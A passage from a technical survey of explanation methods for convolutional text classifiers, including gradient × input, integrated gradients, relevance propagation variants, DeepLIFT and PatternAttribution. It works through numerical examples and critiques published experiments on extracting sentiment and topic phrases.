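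| 33% | 83.10% | 76.72% |
| 20% | 82.67% | 73.20% |

Naïve Bayes reached only 68.62% accuracy on the first and last sentences of each review, a common form of summary, probably because many reviews open with the plot. In the three-author paper, it reached 79.70% on a fifth of the sentences chosen by a simpler ranking based on word2vec, against 82.84% with the convolutional network's ranking. The gradient scores clearly find sentences that express an opinion. But Naïve Bayes is a different classifier, so its accuracy on the extracts doesn't show that the convolutional network relied on the same sentences.

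Hechtlinger (2016), in *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient*, used the gradient norm on a network much closer to Kim's. It had 250 filters of width 3, max-pooling and a linear classifier, and classified 89.2% of IMDB reviews correctly. Hechtlinger ranked the words of a review by the norm and printed each top word with the two words after it, to match the width of the filters. One negative review produced "dull after five", "painfully dull after" and "becomes painfully dull", which he took as a sign that "dull" affected the prediction from all three positions in a filter. In a text containing "ape was outstanding", "ape" had the largest norm of any word, and Hechtlinger suggested that the words after it were the real reason.

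He also averaged gradients over 25,000 test reviews to describe a whole model, but that model was a different kind of network, which received only a list of the words in each review. A linear classifier built from one average gradient per word agreed with this network on 24,907 of the reviews, so the network was almost linear. A convolutional network has no such fixed value per word, because a word's gradient depends on its position in the winning n-grams.

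Some researchers doubted that gradients were necessary. In *Analyzing and Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks in NLP*, Koupaee and Wang (2018) compared gradients with the raw values that the filters give each word before pooling. They averaged both kinds of score for each of 12 parts of speech in two sentiment tasks and a task that separates subjective from objective sentences. The two scores ranked the parts of speech almost the same way. In the two-class sentiment task, for example, the rankings agreed on the first nine places, starting with adjectives, adverbs, nouns and verbs.

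This is weak evidence that the two scores are interchangeable. Averages over 12 categories can agree even if the scores disagree about most individual words. The filters were also one word wide, so the comparison doesn't cover phrases. Some agreement is expected in such a network, because words with high filter values are the maximum for more filters, and only words that are a filter's maximum receive a gradient. Raw filter values also leave out the output weights. Koupaee and Wang show that the output weights favoured the same words in an example sentence, but another network might give a small or negative weight to a filter with high values.

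### What gradient × input calculates

For a network with one convolutional layer, max-pooling, ReLU and a linear output, one can work out exactly what gradient × input measures. If each filter j adds a constant b_j and the output layer adds a constant d_c for class c, the logit is:

logit_c = Σ_j W_cj · ReLU(max_i ⟨u_i, f_j⟩ + b_j) + d_c

If the change to the embeddings is small enough, each filter keeps the same winning n-gram, except where there are exact ties, and positive scores stay positive. Near the given text, the logit is therefore a constant plus a weighted sum of the slot scores in the winning n-grams of filters with positive scores.

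Suppose word t occupies slot k of filter j's winning n-gram. The slot score is ⟨w_t, f_j(k)⟩, and its gradient with respect to w_t is the filter's weights for that slot, f_j(k). Adding up all such cases among the filters with positive scores gives the word's gradient:

g_t = Σ W_cj f_j(k)

Multiplying by the embedding turns each term back into a slot score:

⟨w_t, g_t⟩ = Σ W_cj ⟨w_t, f_j(k)⟩

Gradient × input thus gives each word the sum of its slot scores in winning n-grams, weighted by the output layer. Since every slot of every winning n-gram belongs to exactly one word, adding up the words' scores gives the logit without its constants:

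Σ_t ⟨w_t, g_t⟩ = logit_c − d_c − Σ_j W_cj b_j

The last sum includes only the filters with positive scores.

Take the invented review "great battery that works very well" and a network with two filters of width 2 and no constants. Filter A has an output weight of 0.8 for "positive" and selects "very well", with slot scores of 1.0 and 2.5. Filter B has a weight of 0.4 and selects "works very", with slot scores of 1.5 and 0.5. The logit is 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.4 × 2.0 = 3.6, and the words share it as follows:

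| Word | Through filter A | Through filter B | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| battery | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| that | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| works | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| very | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| well | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The sum rule also holds for deeper networks built from ReLU layers. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that the output of such a network equals gradient × input plus one term per constant, or gradient × input alone if the network has no constants. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) restates the result for each class separately and confirms it numerically to within rounding error. It also warns that dropout, which switches off random units during training, must be inactive, because otherwise each pass would run through a different network.

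The derivation explains the gradient norm of "ape" in Hechtlinger's example. The gradient g_t contains the filter's weights for a slot but not the embedding of the word in that slot. If "was outstanding" is enough to make a 3-gram win, any word before it receives the same gradient. "Film" in "film was outstanding" would have the same norm as "ape", provided that the same n-grams won. The norm is therefore largest where replacing the word could change the logit most, whereas gradient × input measures how much the current word contributes.

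Neither score credits an n-gram that scores just below the one a filter selects. In the example, "great" scores zero. Suppose that "great battery" scores 3.3 on filter A, just below the 3.5 of "very well". If someone deleted "very well", filter A would select "great battery" and the filter's contribution would fall by only 0.16. Yet gradient × input and integrated gradients from a zero baseline both credit "very well" with 2.8 through this filter. The Shapley value, which averages an item's effect over every order in which the items could be added, would divide the pooled score of 3.5 into 1.85 for "very well" and 1.65 for "great battery". Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the output is the smaller of two numbers, and consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

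Repeated phrases cause a related difficulty. If a review contains "very well" twice, both occurrences have the same score and the gradient is undefined. Depending on the software, one occurrence then receives all the credit or both share it, so an extraction method that counts occurrences should treat them as one phrase.

### Constants and baselines

Integrated gradients from a zero baseline agrees with gradient × input when the filters have no constants. At each point along the path, every embedding is scaled by the same factor, so every slot score and filter score is scaled by that factor too. Max-pooling therefore selects the same n-grams, the same filters are active, and the gradient stays the same. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove this for every network in which multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output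 by the same number. Networks that combine ReLU, max-pooling and layers without constants have this property. Sarpong and Commey write that gradient × input satisfies completeness only when the function is linear. This condition is too strict, because gradient × input also satisfies completeness for these nonlinear networks.

A constant in the output layer doesn't affect the word scores, because it doesn't change the gradients and is also present at the baseline. A constant in a filter can change them. Suppose filter A adds −0.7, which lowers its score for "very well" from 3.5 to 2.8. On the path from zero, the filter becomes active only once the slot scores total 0.7, so it is inactive for the first fifth of the path. Integrated gradients therefore gives the words four fifths of their earlier scores through this filter, 0.64 for "very" and 1.60 for "well". These add up to the filter's contribution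 of 0.8 × 2.8 = 2.24. Gradient × input still gives 0.80 and 2.00, which add up to 2.80, and the constant accounts for the difference as a separate term of 0.8 × −0.7 = −0.56.

In this case, integrated gradients divides the constant among the words in proportion to their slot scores, just as Cheng and colleagues' convolution attribution does. When the constant cancels nearly all of a filter's score, the words therefore receive almost nothing, even if their slot scores are large. This distortion is in the opposite direction from the one in the earlier example with a positive constant. If filter A adds +0.7 instead, it is active along the whole path, and both gradient methods give 0.80 and 2.00. The extra 0.56 is part of the output at the baseline, where the filter already returns 0.7.

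The zero vector is only one possible baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the model's output is close to zero, and suggest the zero embedding for text. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls zero a reasonable but arbitrary choice. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) also lists the average embedding and the vectors that models use for unknown, masked or padding words.

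In a one-layer network, a baseline with the same vector in every position gives all n-grams the same score. Along the path from the baseline to the input, each n-gram's score is a weighted average of that common score and its final score, so the n-gram with the highest final score has the highest score throughout. As long as its filter remains active, each word in that n-gram receives the output weight times the difference between its slot score and the baseline vector's score in that slot.

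Suppose the average embedding scores 0.5 in every slot of filters A and B. The logit at this baseline is 1.2, which leaves 2.4 to divide among the words. "Well" receives 1.6, and "works" and "very" receive 0.4 each, although "very" received clearly more than "works" with a zero baseline. Both results are correct, but the average baseline credits a word only for what it contributes beyond an average word in the same slot, which may be closer to what people mean by an important word.

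A baseline with different vectors in different positions, such as another review, is harder to interpret. Max pooling can then select an n-gram partway along the path, where the input is not a real text, and the n-gram's words receive credit even if it is selected in neither review.

Integrated gradients is more useful when a network has a hidden layer. The hidden unit in the earlier example outputs 1 from two pooled scores of 2 and a constant of −3, and gradient × input gives each n-gram a score of 2. The unit is active only on the last quarter of the path from zero, so integrated gradients gives each n-gram 0.5. These scores add up to the unit's output, but they still depend on the baseline. If the first n-gram already scores 2 at the baseline, the second receives the whole 1. Sarpong and Commey show the same dependence with the product of two numbers and conclude that the two answers come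 from different comparisons.

The scores also depend on whether they are computed for the logit or the probability. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* tests integrated gradients on both. If the logit for "negative" is fixed at 0 in the example, the probability of "positive" is 0.973, which is 0.473 above the 0.5 of an empty text. Softmax is nearly flat there, so gradient × input on the probability adds up to only 0.09, while integrated gradients adds up to the full 0.473. The words keep the same order in both cases, so the difference matters mainly when comparing or adding scores from several texts, as a list of phrases for the whole network requires.

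The hyperbolic tangent flattens each filter's score separately, which can change the ranking of the words. At a filter score of 3, its output is 0.995 and its slope is about 0.01. Gradient × input then gives the n-gram a score of only 0.03 before multiplying by the output weight, while integrated gradients gives it 0.995. Denil and colleagues' network used this function, so their method may have ranked some of the strongest evidence too low.

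### From word scores to phrases

Gradient methods score single words, so extracting phrases requires another rule. One option is to add up the word scores in every window of a fixed length. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) did this in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, using word scores from relevance propagation and windows as wide as the network's filters. In the battery review, the top three 2-grams by summed gradient score are "very well" (3.0), "works very" (1.6) and "that works" (0.6).

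These sums are not contributions to the logit. The sums for "very well" and "works very" both count "very", so together they come to 4.6, more than the whole logit of 3.6. Tracing the filters back gives 2.8 for "very well" and 0.8 for "works very". Sums also favour longer windows when the scores are positive, since "works very well" reaches 3.6. Averages favour shorter ones: "well" alone has 2.0, "very well" 1.5 and "works very well" 1.2. Anyone comparing phrases of different lengths must therefore decide how many words a phrase should have, because the gradients don't determine this.

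Another option is to keep the words that score above a threshold and join adjacent ones. The resulting phrase depends on the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 gives "works very well", 0.8 gives "very well", and 1.5 leaves only "well". If a word in the middle falls below the threshold, the phrase splits into two fragments.

High-scoring words are often far apart. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni give explanations for an Amazon review that their network classified as positive with a probability of only 0.514. LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the network's predictions for altered copies of the text, selected "comfortably", "wanted" and "helps". Relevance propagation selected "are", "not" and "6". None of these words is very informative alone. "Comfortably" comes from a complaint that the handles "didn't fit comfortably".

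Adding up the relevance scores in each window produced more readable phrases, but two methods can still disagree about which class a readable phrase supports. One of these phrases, "not what I wanted", appeared as evidence for the positive class, while Grad-CAM-Text, another method in the same comparison, listed it as evidence against that class.

Scores with opposite signs can also cancel. A word that adds 2.0 to the logit through one filter and subtracts 2.0 through another has a score of zero, although both filters depend on it. Words within a phrase may cancel in the same way. In Jacovi and colleagues' example "'m not pleased", only "not" has a negative slot score. Keeping only the positive words would leave "'m" and "pleased", which reverses the meaning. Absolute values would keep "not" in the phrase but hide that it lowers the score. It is safer to store each filter's contributions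 separately and add them only after choosing the phrase.

Grad-CAM-Text avoids part of this problem by scoring whole n-grams before it scores words. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni adapted it from Grad-CAM, a method for images, because their network had a hidden layer and the thresholds of Jacovi and colleagues didn't apply. For class j and filter k, the effect of the winning n-gram is:

E_jk = max(∂FC(v)_j / ∂v_k, 0) × v_k

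Here v_k is the filter's pooled score, and FC is the layers between the pooled scores and the logits. The derivative shows how strongly the filter's pooled score affects the class logit, and the maximum removes filters that lower that logit. With a single linear output layer, the derivative is the output weight, so the formula is the traceback from pooled scores to n-grams without its negative terms.

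A word's effect is the sum of the effects of all winning n-grams that contain it. Grad-CAM-Text scores each winning n-gram by adding up its word effects, then selects the highest-scoring n-grams that don't overlap. In the battery review, "works very" has an effect of 0.8 and "very well" has 2.8, so the word effects are 0.8 for "works", 3.6 for "very" and 2.8 for "well". "Very well" therefore scores 6.4 and "works very" scores 4.4. The method selects "very well" and excludes "works very" because the two share a word.

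Because every word receives the full effect of its n-gram, a negative slot score can't remove a word from the phrase. But the totals can only rank n-grams, since their sum no longer has a meaning. They also favour wide filters. A 4-gram with an effect of 1.0 has a total of at least 4.0, while a separate 2-gram with an effect of 1.5 may have only 3.0. Dividing each total by the number of words would remove this advantage. The formula also takes a maximum, so if an n-gram wins on one filter that supports the class and on another that opposes it, its total for the class includes only the support.

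### Learning to highlight continuous passages

One can train a second network to select continuous passages from the start, instead of joining scattered words afterwards. Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) do this in *What You Read is What You Classify* with a network they call the Explainer. For each class, it gives every token (a word or other unit of the input) a mask value between 0 and 1. Multiplying the token's embedding by this value shortens the embedding without changing its direction. The classifier's weights stay fixed while the Explainer learns.

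The training objective has four terms. The first rewards masks that let the classifier predict the right class from the masked input, and the second rewards masks that make the classifier as uncertain as possible when it receives only the hidden part. The third limits how much of the input stays visible. The fourth penalises differences between neighbouring mask values, which produces continuous passages.

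Berman and colleagues tested the method on DNA, with a transformer that classifies sequences of about 250 tokens by the organism they come from. The table gives balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally, at three levels of biological classification:

| Input | Superkingdom | Phylum | Genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 99.05% | 97.39% | 71.65% |
| With the mask | 98.39% | 95.51% | 69.88% |
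| With the mask reversed | 46.70% | 28.21% | 5.71% |
| With mask values rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.42% | 52.6% | 40.86% |

The difference between the mask and its reverse shows that the Explainer finds useful parts of the sequence. But the masks hide little, with an average value of 0.73 and about two thirds of the values above 0.5. Rounding the values to 0 or 1 lowers the accuracy sharply, so the classifier also used tokens that the mask had only weakened, and the highlighted passages leave these out. The sequences had an average of 3.35 visible passages of about 51 tokens each, far longer than the phrases that a text convolutional network detects.

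The Explainer took 15 hours and 40 minutes to train, then produced masks for 103,638 test sequences in 20 minutes. LIME needed 26 seconds for each sequence at each level of classification, and in the example Berman and colleagues print, its important tokens were spread across the whole sequence. The Explainer's masks were smoother, but partly because of the penalty on differences between neighbouring mask values. If a classifier relied on two separate words, the Explainer might highlight everything between them because one long passage incurs a smaller penalty than two short ones.

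Berman and colleagues expect the method to work on text but leave this to future work. A one-layer text convolutional network would be a good test case, because the effect of a mask on its filters is known exactly. Masking a word with a value of 0.25 cuts each of its slot scores to a quarter, so one could recompute the winning n-grams and see which highlighted words contributed nothing.

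## Relevance propagation and other changed backward rules

A gradient can be zero even when the inputs have raised the output, as in the example that motivated integrated gradients. Suppose a hidden unit adds the pooled scores of two filters but never outputs more than 1. If a review contains both "total waste" and "broke immediately", and each phrase gives its filter a score of 1, the unit's gradient is zero because a small change in either score leaves the output at 1. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, call this saturation and point out that deleting one phrase at a time also fails, since the other phrase keeps the output at 1.

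Gradients also tend to look noisy in image networks, and they don't sum to the prediction. Squared gradients sum to the squared length of the gradient vector, which doesn't measure the evidence for a class. Several groups therefore kept the backward pass but changed the rule for passing scores from each layer to the one below.

### The basic rule

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation for images in 2015. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, were the first to apply it to language. The method gives the logit of one chosen class to that class's output as its relevance, and zero to every other class. Each unit then divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its value:

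z_ij = x_i w_ij

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j

Here x_i is the value of input i, w_ij is its weight in unit j, and R_j is the relevance of unit j. The shares of each unit's relevance add up to 1, so every layer has the same total relevance as the logit. At max-pooling, the n-gram with the highest activation for a filter receives all of that filter's relevance. At the input, a word's relevance is the sum of the relevance of each number in its embedding.

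In the earlier review "great battery that works very well", filter A gives "very" and "well" slot scores of 1.0 and 2.5. Its output weight is 0.8, so the phrase contributes 0.8 × 3.5 = 2.8 to the logit. Dividing this relevance in proportion to the slot scores gives 0.80 to "very" and 2.00 to "well", the same as gradient × input.

The two methods agree in every ReLU network without constants. Suppose the relevance of each unit j equals its value x_j times its gradient g_j. The value of an active unit is the sum of its inputs' contributions, so the denominator in the rule is x_j, and it cancels:

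R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij / x_j) · x_j g_j = x_i Σ_j w_ij g_j = x_i g_i

Inactive units have no relevance and pass back no gradient. The relation holds for the logit, whose gradient with respect to itself is 1, so it also holds for every layer down to the embeddings. Max-pooling preserves it because relevance and gradient go to the same n-gram. Shrikumar and colleagues credit the result partly to their earlier paper, *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016). The basic rule therefore gives nothing new on such a network, and results can differ only through constants, stabilising terms and separate treatment of positive and negative contributions.

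### Variants of the rule

Arras and colleagues divide a filter's constant equally among its inputs, which gives each word in the window the same share. If filter A has a constant of −0.7, its contribution to the logit falls to 2.24, and three methods split it differently:

| Method | very | well | Separate constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 2.00 | −0.56 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.64 | 1.60 | none |
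| Relevance propagation with equal shares | 0.52 | 1.72 | none |

Equal sharing avoids the extreme values that proportional sharing can produce, but it gives part of the constant even to a word with a slot score of zero. The output layer's constant is likewise split equally among the filters, including those with a pooled score of zero. In such a filter, all n-grams tie for the maximum, so the software must pick one to receive the relevance. With hundreds of filters each share is tiny, but it is not evidence about any phrase.

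The epsilon variant adds a small number to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum, to prevent division by a number close to zero. Arras and colleagues use 0.01 and also distribute this term among the inputs to keep the total the same. For a score of 3.5 the effect is negligible. But if a filter with an output weight of 1 has slot scores of 3.00 and −2.98, the basic rule gives the two words exactly those values, while the epsilon variant gives them about 2.00 and −1.98. Sarpong and Commey list the epsilon variant as coinciding with gradient × input on ReLU networks without constants, but this is a good approximation only when the scores are large compared with epsilon.

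Positive-only rules change much more. They divide a unit's relevance among its positive contributions and ignore the negative ones:

R_i = Σ_j ([z_ij]⁺ / Σ_k [z_kj]⁺) R_j

A more general version multiplies the positive shares by α and subtracts the negative shares multiplied by β, where α − β = 1. The positive-only rule has α = 1 and β = 0. Another common choice is α = 2 and β = 1.

On text, these rules act on single numbers in an embedding rather than on whole words. A word with a negative slot score usually has some positive products among its 50 or 300, so a positive-only rule can count it as support. Take the 3-gram "'m not pleased" from Jacovi and colleagues, with slot scores of 2.59, −3.40 and 5.05. The sums of positive and negative products below are invented to match those scores, and the output weight is 1:

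| Word | Positive products | Negative products | Basic rule | Positive-only | α = 2, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 'm | 4.00 | −1.41 | 2.59 | 1.36 | 1.99 |
| not | 2.00 | −5.40 | −3.40 | 0.68 | −1.42 |
| pleased | 6.50 | −1.45 | 5.05 | 2.20 | 3.67 |

Each method's scores add up to 4.24, apart from rounding, but the positive-only rule counts "not" as evidence of satisfaction. An extracted phrase would therefore include "not" for the wrong reason.

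Deep Taylor decomposition, a related method, uses the positive-only rule for layers whose inputs are never negative. Embeddings contain negative numbers, and one of its rules for such inputs divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. In a text network, this would give each slot a fixed share of the filter's relevance, regardless of the word in it. The rule could still locate the winning n-gram but not identify which of its words mattered.

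### Relevance for news topics

Arras and colleagues tested relevance propagation on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of 11,314 training and 7,532 test posts on twenty topics. Their network resembled Kim's, with 800 filters of width 2 over fixed word2vec embeddings, and classified 80.19% of the test posts correctly. A longer study, *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016), added networks with filters of width 1 and 3 and a support vector machine that used word frequencies. All four models were close to 80% accurate.

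To test the scores, they deleted up to 50 words from each of the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 words, by setting the words' embeddings to zero. They chose the words by relevance, by squared gradient norm, or at random. In correctly classified posts, deleting the words ranked highest for the true topic lowered accuracy fastest when the ranking came from relevance propagation. In misclassified posts, accuracy rose when they deleted either the words with the lowest relevance to the true topic or those with the highest relevance to the wrongly predicted topic. Deleting words with a low gradient norm had less effect than deleting random words, because most low-norm words had no influence in either direction.

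The results support using signed scores rather than unsigned ones. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives an example in which the same kind of network classified a post as medical. Both methods marked "sickness" and "discomfort", but only relevance propagation showed that "astronaut" and "Shuttle" counted against the medical topic.

Arras and colleagues did not include gradient × input, so their experiments provide much less evidence about how relevance propagation compares with it. In their network, the two methods differ only in how they treat the constants and the stabilising term. Setting a word's embedding to zero also removes exactly the slot scores that the basic rule credits to that word. As long as the same n-grams win and their filters stay active, the logit falls by the word's gradient × input score, so the test was likely to favour a method that measures contributions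 from zero.

The network with single-word filters lost accuracy more slowly than the two with wider filters when the most relevant words were deleted. Arras and colleagues suggest that deleting a word also makes its neighbours harder for wider filters to process. They call the difference weak evidence that the wider filters had learned word pairs and triples.

Arras and colleagues also listed the 30 most relevant words for three of the topics. For space, the network's list began with "spacecraft" (11.0) and "orbit" (10.8), while the support vector machine's list included names such as "henry". They took this as a sign that the network's decisions were more explainable. However, 79.1% of the 201 occurrences of "henry" in the training data were in posts about space, so the support vector machine had probably learned to use the name. If so, listing it was faithful to the model, even though "orbit"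 is more plausible.

In a further test, they summarised each post as a vector by multiplying every word's embedding by its relevance to the predicted topic and adding up the results. A finer version multiplied each number in the embedding by its own relevance. They then classified half of the posts by the topics of the most similar vectors in the other half, and averaged the results over ten random splits:

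| Weighting of the embeddings | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Relevance of each number | 80.76% |
| Squared gradient of each number | 79.93% |
| Relevance of each word | 78.47% |
| Squared gradient norm of each word | 77.67% |
| TF-IDF (word frequency, adjusted for rarity) | 68.16% |
| Equal weights | 62.08% |

Arras and colleagues propose this accuracy as a measure of a model's "explanatory power". But the weights were calculated for the topic the network had predicted, so the vectors already contained information about its decision. The best result nearly matches the network's own accuracy of 80.19%, as one would expect if the vectors mainly encoded that decision. The margin over squared gradients is under one percentage point.

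### Signed gradients against relevance

Xiong, Ni'mah and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model*, compared relevance propagation with a gradient that keeps its sign. Their network, TextCNN, had filters of width 3, 4 and 5. They trained it separately on Yelp reviews, on complaints about financial products, and on 961 reports in which a bank rated customers as high or low risk.

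They objected to deleting words because it also disturbs the phrases around them. Instead, they added up the scores for each position in the embedding over a whole text and set the highest-scoring positions to zero in every word. With 150 positions removed, the network classified these shares of the texts correctly:

| Class | Random positions | Signed gradient | Relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
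| Positive reviews | 92.7% | 96.4% | 2.1% |
| Negative reviews | 92.35% | 98.05% | 95.65% |
| High-risk reports | 98.79% | 100% | 89% |
| Low-risk reports | 100% | 95.18% | 6.02% |

Relevance propagation identified positions that the network needed to predict positive reviews and low-risk reports, but the positions it identified for the other two classes had little effect on predictions. Perhaps the network predicts "negative" or "high risk" by default when it detects little evidence, in which case removing the evidence for those classes would not change the prediction. The paper doesn't test this.

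The signed gradient was a weak baseline because it ignores the embedding's values. When an embedding entry is negative and its gradient is positive, the entry lowers the logit, but the signed gradient counts it as support. Gholizadeh and Zhou (2021), in *Model Explainability in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing*, say that summing a word's gradient entries is an inappropriate way to get a signed score. Like the news experiments, this comparison does not show whether relevance propagation has any advantage over gradient × input.

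### DeepLIFT and its reference input

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, explains the difference between the output for a text and the output for a chosen reference input. It runs both inputs through the network and records how much each unit's value changes. For a linear layer, each input's contribution is its own change times its weight. For a function with one input, such as a ReLU, the Rescale rule replaces the gradient with the ratio of the two changes:

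m = Δy / Δx

Here Δx is the change in the function's input and Δy is the change in its output. Multiplying the ratios Δy/Δx and the weights backwards through the network, as the chain rule does with gradients, gives contributions that add up to the total change in the network's output.

In the saturated example, the output rises from 0 to 1 while the sum of the two pooled scores rises from 0 to 2. DeepLIFT uses the ratio of these changes, 0.5, so each phrase receives 0.5 even though the gradient is zero. DeepLIFT also avoids a jump in attribution that constants cause in gradient × input. When a ReLU with a constant of −10 receives an input of 10.01, gradient × input assigns 10.01 to the input and −10 to the constant. DeepLIFT with a reference of zero assigns the whole output, 0.01, to the input.

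For a zero reference, filter A, with its constant of −0.7, has a ratio of 2.8/3.5 = 0.8. "Very" receives 0.64 and "well" 1.60. These values match those from integrated gradients but require only a single backward pass. The two methods don't always agree. If a network outputs the smaller of two numbers through a ReLU, the Rescale rule can give all the credit to one of them. Shrikumar and colleagues developed another rule, RevealCancel, which handles positive and negative changes separately.

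They advise choosing the reference by asking what one wants to measure differences against. For DNA, they used typical letter frequencies or averaged the scores over shuffled copies of the sequence. One could shuffle the words of a review in the same way. The scores would add up to the difference that word order made to the logit. This would suit a search for phrases but would help little in finding single words that are strong evidence in any order.

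### PatternAttribution

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) argue in *Learning how to explain neural networks* that a model's weights are a poor guide to what it detects. They divide the input into a signal, which varies with the output, and a distractor, which carries no information about it. Much of a trained weight vector may serve only to cancel the distractor.

Their example has two inputs. The signal is the target y times (1, 0), and the distractor is a random number times (1, 1). Subtracting the second input from the first recovers y, so the best weights are (1, −1). If y is 0.5 and the random number is 2, the inputs are 2.5 and 2. The basic rule assigns them relevances of 2.5 and −2, although the second input contains only the distractor.

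PatternAttribution estimates the direction of the signal from data. For a linear unit with input vector x, the estimate is

a = cov[x, y] / σ_y²

where cov[x, y] is the covariance of each input with the output and σ_y² is the variance of the output. In the backward pass, the method replaces each weight with the product of the weight and the matching entry of a. In the example, a is (1, 0), so the first input receives 0.5 and the second receives 0.

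Whether this is an improvement depends on what the explanation is for. On its own, the second input is useless for predicting y, and PatternAttribution shows this. But the model uses that input, and raising it by 1 lowers the output by 1. Someone who wants to know what the model computed has good reason to prefer the basic rule, despite its larger and noisier scores.

Harbecke, Schwarzenberg and Alt (2018), in *Learning Explanations from Language Data*, applied PatternAttribution to a text network with 150 filters of width 2 and a layer of 128 units before the output. The network classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative with an F1 score of 0.875. They summed the scores over each word's embedding and coloured the words by the totals. Pairs of words with a clear sentiment stood out, common function words received little colour, and no word was highlighted on its own.

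The only quantitative result is the F1 score, which measures the classifier rather than the explanations. The only evidence for the explanations is a set of coloured example reviews that Harbecke and colleagues judged meaningful. They ran no deletion test and made no comparison with another method. The highlighted pairs also don't prove that the network combined the two words, since a filter of width 2 always passes its relevance to two neighbouring words. Gholizadeh and Zhou note that relevance propagation cannot separate the effect of single words from the joint effect of an n-gram, which applies here too.

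Harbecke and colleagues also found a gap in the theory. Kindermans and colleagues judge an estimate of the signal by subtracting it from the input and measuring how little information about the output remains. An estimate consisting of the signal plus twice the distractor gets a perfect score, because the remainder is pure distractor. Harbecke and colleagues propose a criterion that also covers the estimate itself, but leave its use to future work.

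### Explanations that barely depend on the class

Some changed rules produce clear pictures that have little to do with the prediction. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) studied guided backpropagation, which is like an ordinary gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back. They proved that in a network with one convolutional layer, random weights and enough filters, the result is approximately the input image, whichever class is being explained. In VGG-16, a trained image network, guided backpropagation recovered parts of the image, and the result hardly changed between classes. DeconvNet, a similar method, behaved the same way in networks with max-pooling.

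Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a different cause in positive-only relevance propagation. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a table of non-negative shares, and repeated multiplication tends to produce similar distributions wherever the relevance starts. Suppose each layer has two units and passes 60% of a unit's relevance to the matching unit below and 40% to the other. Relevance that starts entirely in one unit is split 60 to 40 after one layer, 52 to 48 after two and 50.4 to 49.6 after three. If it starts in the other unit, the split after three layers is 49.6 to 50.4. After enough layers, the output can change only the overall size or sign of the explanation.

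On VGG-16, the positive-only maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. Sixt and colleagues also sent random relevance vectors back through each network and measured how similar they became. Even in their smallest network, with four convolutional and two dense layers, the median cosine similarity under the positive-only rule was above 0.999999, where 1 means the same direction. The vectors also converged under PatternAttribution, but more slowly. They did not converge under the basic rule or under DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions influence each other.

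The convergence argument is weak for a text network with one convolutional layer and a linear output. Relevance passes through a single matrix of shares between the filters and the words, so there is no long product of matrices to converge. Filters whose winning n-grams don't overlap send their relevance to different words. If two classes rely on different filters, even the positive-only rule gives them different explanations.

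The proof by Nie and colleagues covers a single convolutional layer, but its conditions fit text poorly. The number of filters it requires grows with filter size. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough for image filters with 27 weights. A text filter over three 300-number embeddings has 900 weights, so the same bound would require roughly 33 times as many filters. The proof also assumes that the output weights are unrelated to the filters, which isn't true after training, and its extension to max-pooling assumes small pooling windows rather than one window over the whole text. In a trained one-layer text network, the only effect of guided backpropagation is to remove the filters with negative output weights for the class, as Grad-CAM-Text does. The explanation still depends on the class but omits the evidence against it.

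Positive-only rules can also give evidence the wrong sign in a shallow network. Suppose one filter adds 0.5 to a logit and another subtracts 1.5, so the logit is −1.0. The rule ignores the second filter and assigns the whole −1.0 to the first, whose words then appear as evidence against the class they support. This can easily happen when explaining a class that the network rejected.

The objection does not apply to the results of Arras and colleagues or Xiong and colleagues, because both groups used forms of the basic rule. Xiong and colleagues also found direct evidence that their scores depended on the class. They took 415 complaints that the network had correctly assigned to bank accounts and removed the 150 embedding positions most relevant to that class. The network then assigned 37 of the complaints to credit reporting. When they instead removed the positions whose relevance differed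 most between bank accounts and credit reporting, the network assigned 100 complaints to credit reporting.

Text networks with one or two hidden layers, such as the one Harbecke and colleagues used, lie between these cases. Sixt and colleagues tested only networks with at least six layers, and how fast the explanations converge depends on the weights. One can check a particular network by explaining two classes for the same text, or by replacing the output weights with random ones and recalculating the scores. If the ranking of the words hardly changes, the phrases built from it cannot explain why the network chose one class over another.

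## From single explanations to a list of patterns

The methods so far explain the network's prediction for one text at a time. To describe the network as a whole, researchers apply these methods to many texts and collect the high-scoring phrases. They then reduce variants to one form, group similar phrases, rank them for each class, and test the finished list on new texts. Each step involves choices, so two people who start from the same attributions can end up with different lists.

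### Collecting, normalising and grouping

In a one-layer network, the natural phrases to collect are the winning n-grams, along with what each adds to the logit. Texts in which a phrase occurs without winning are also worth recording. Suppose "not worth" appears in 100 reviews but wins in only 40, where it adds an average of 1.5 to the "negative" logit. Its average contribution over all 100 reviews is then 0.6, which is the effect to expect in a review that contains the phrase, whether or not it wins.

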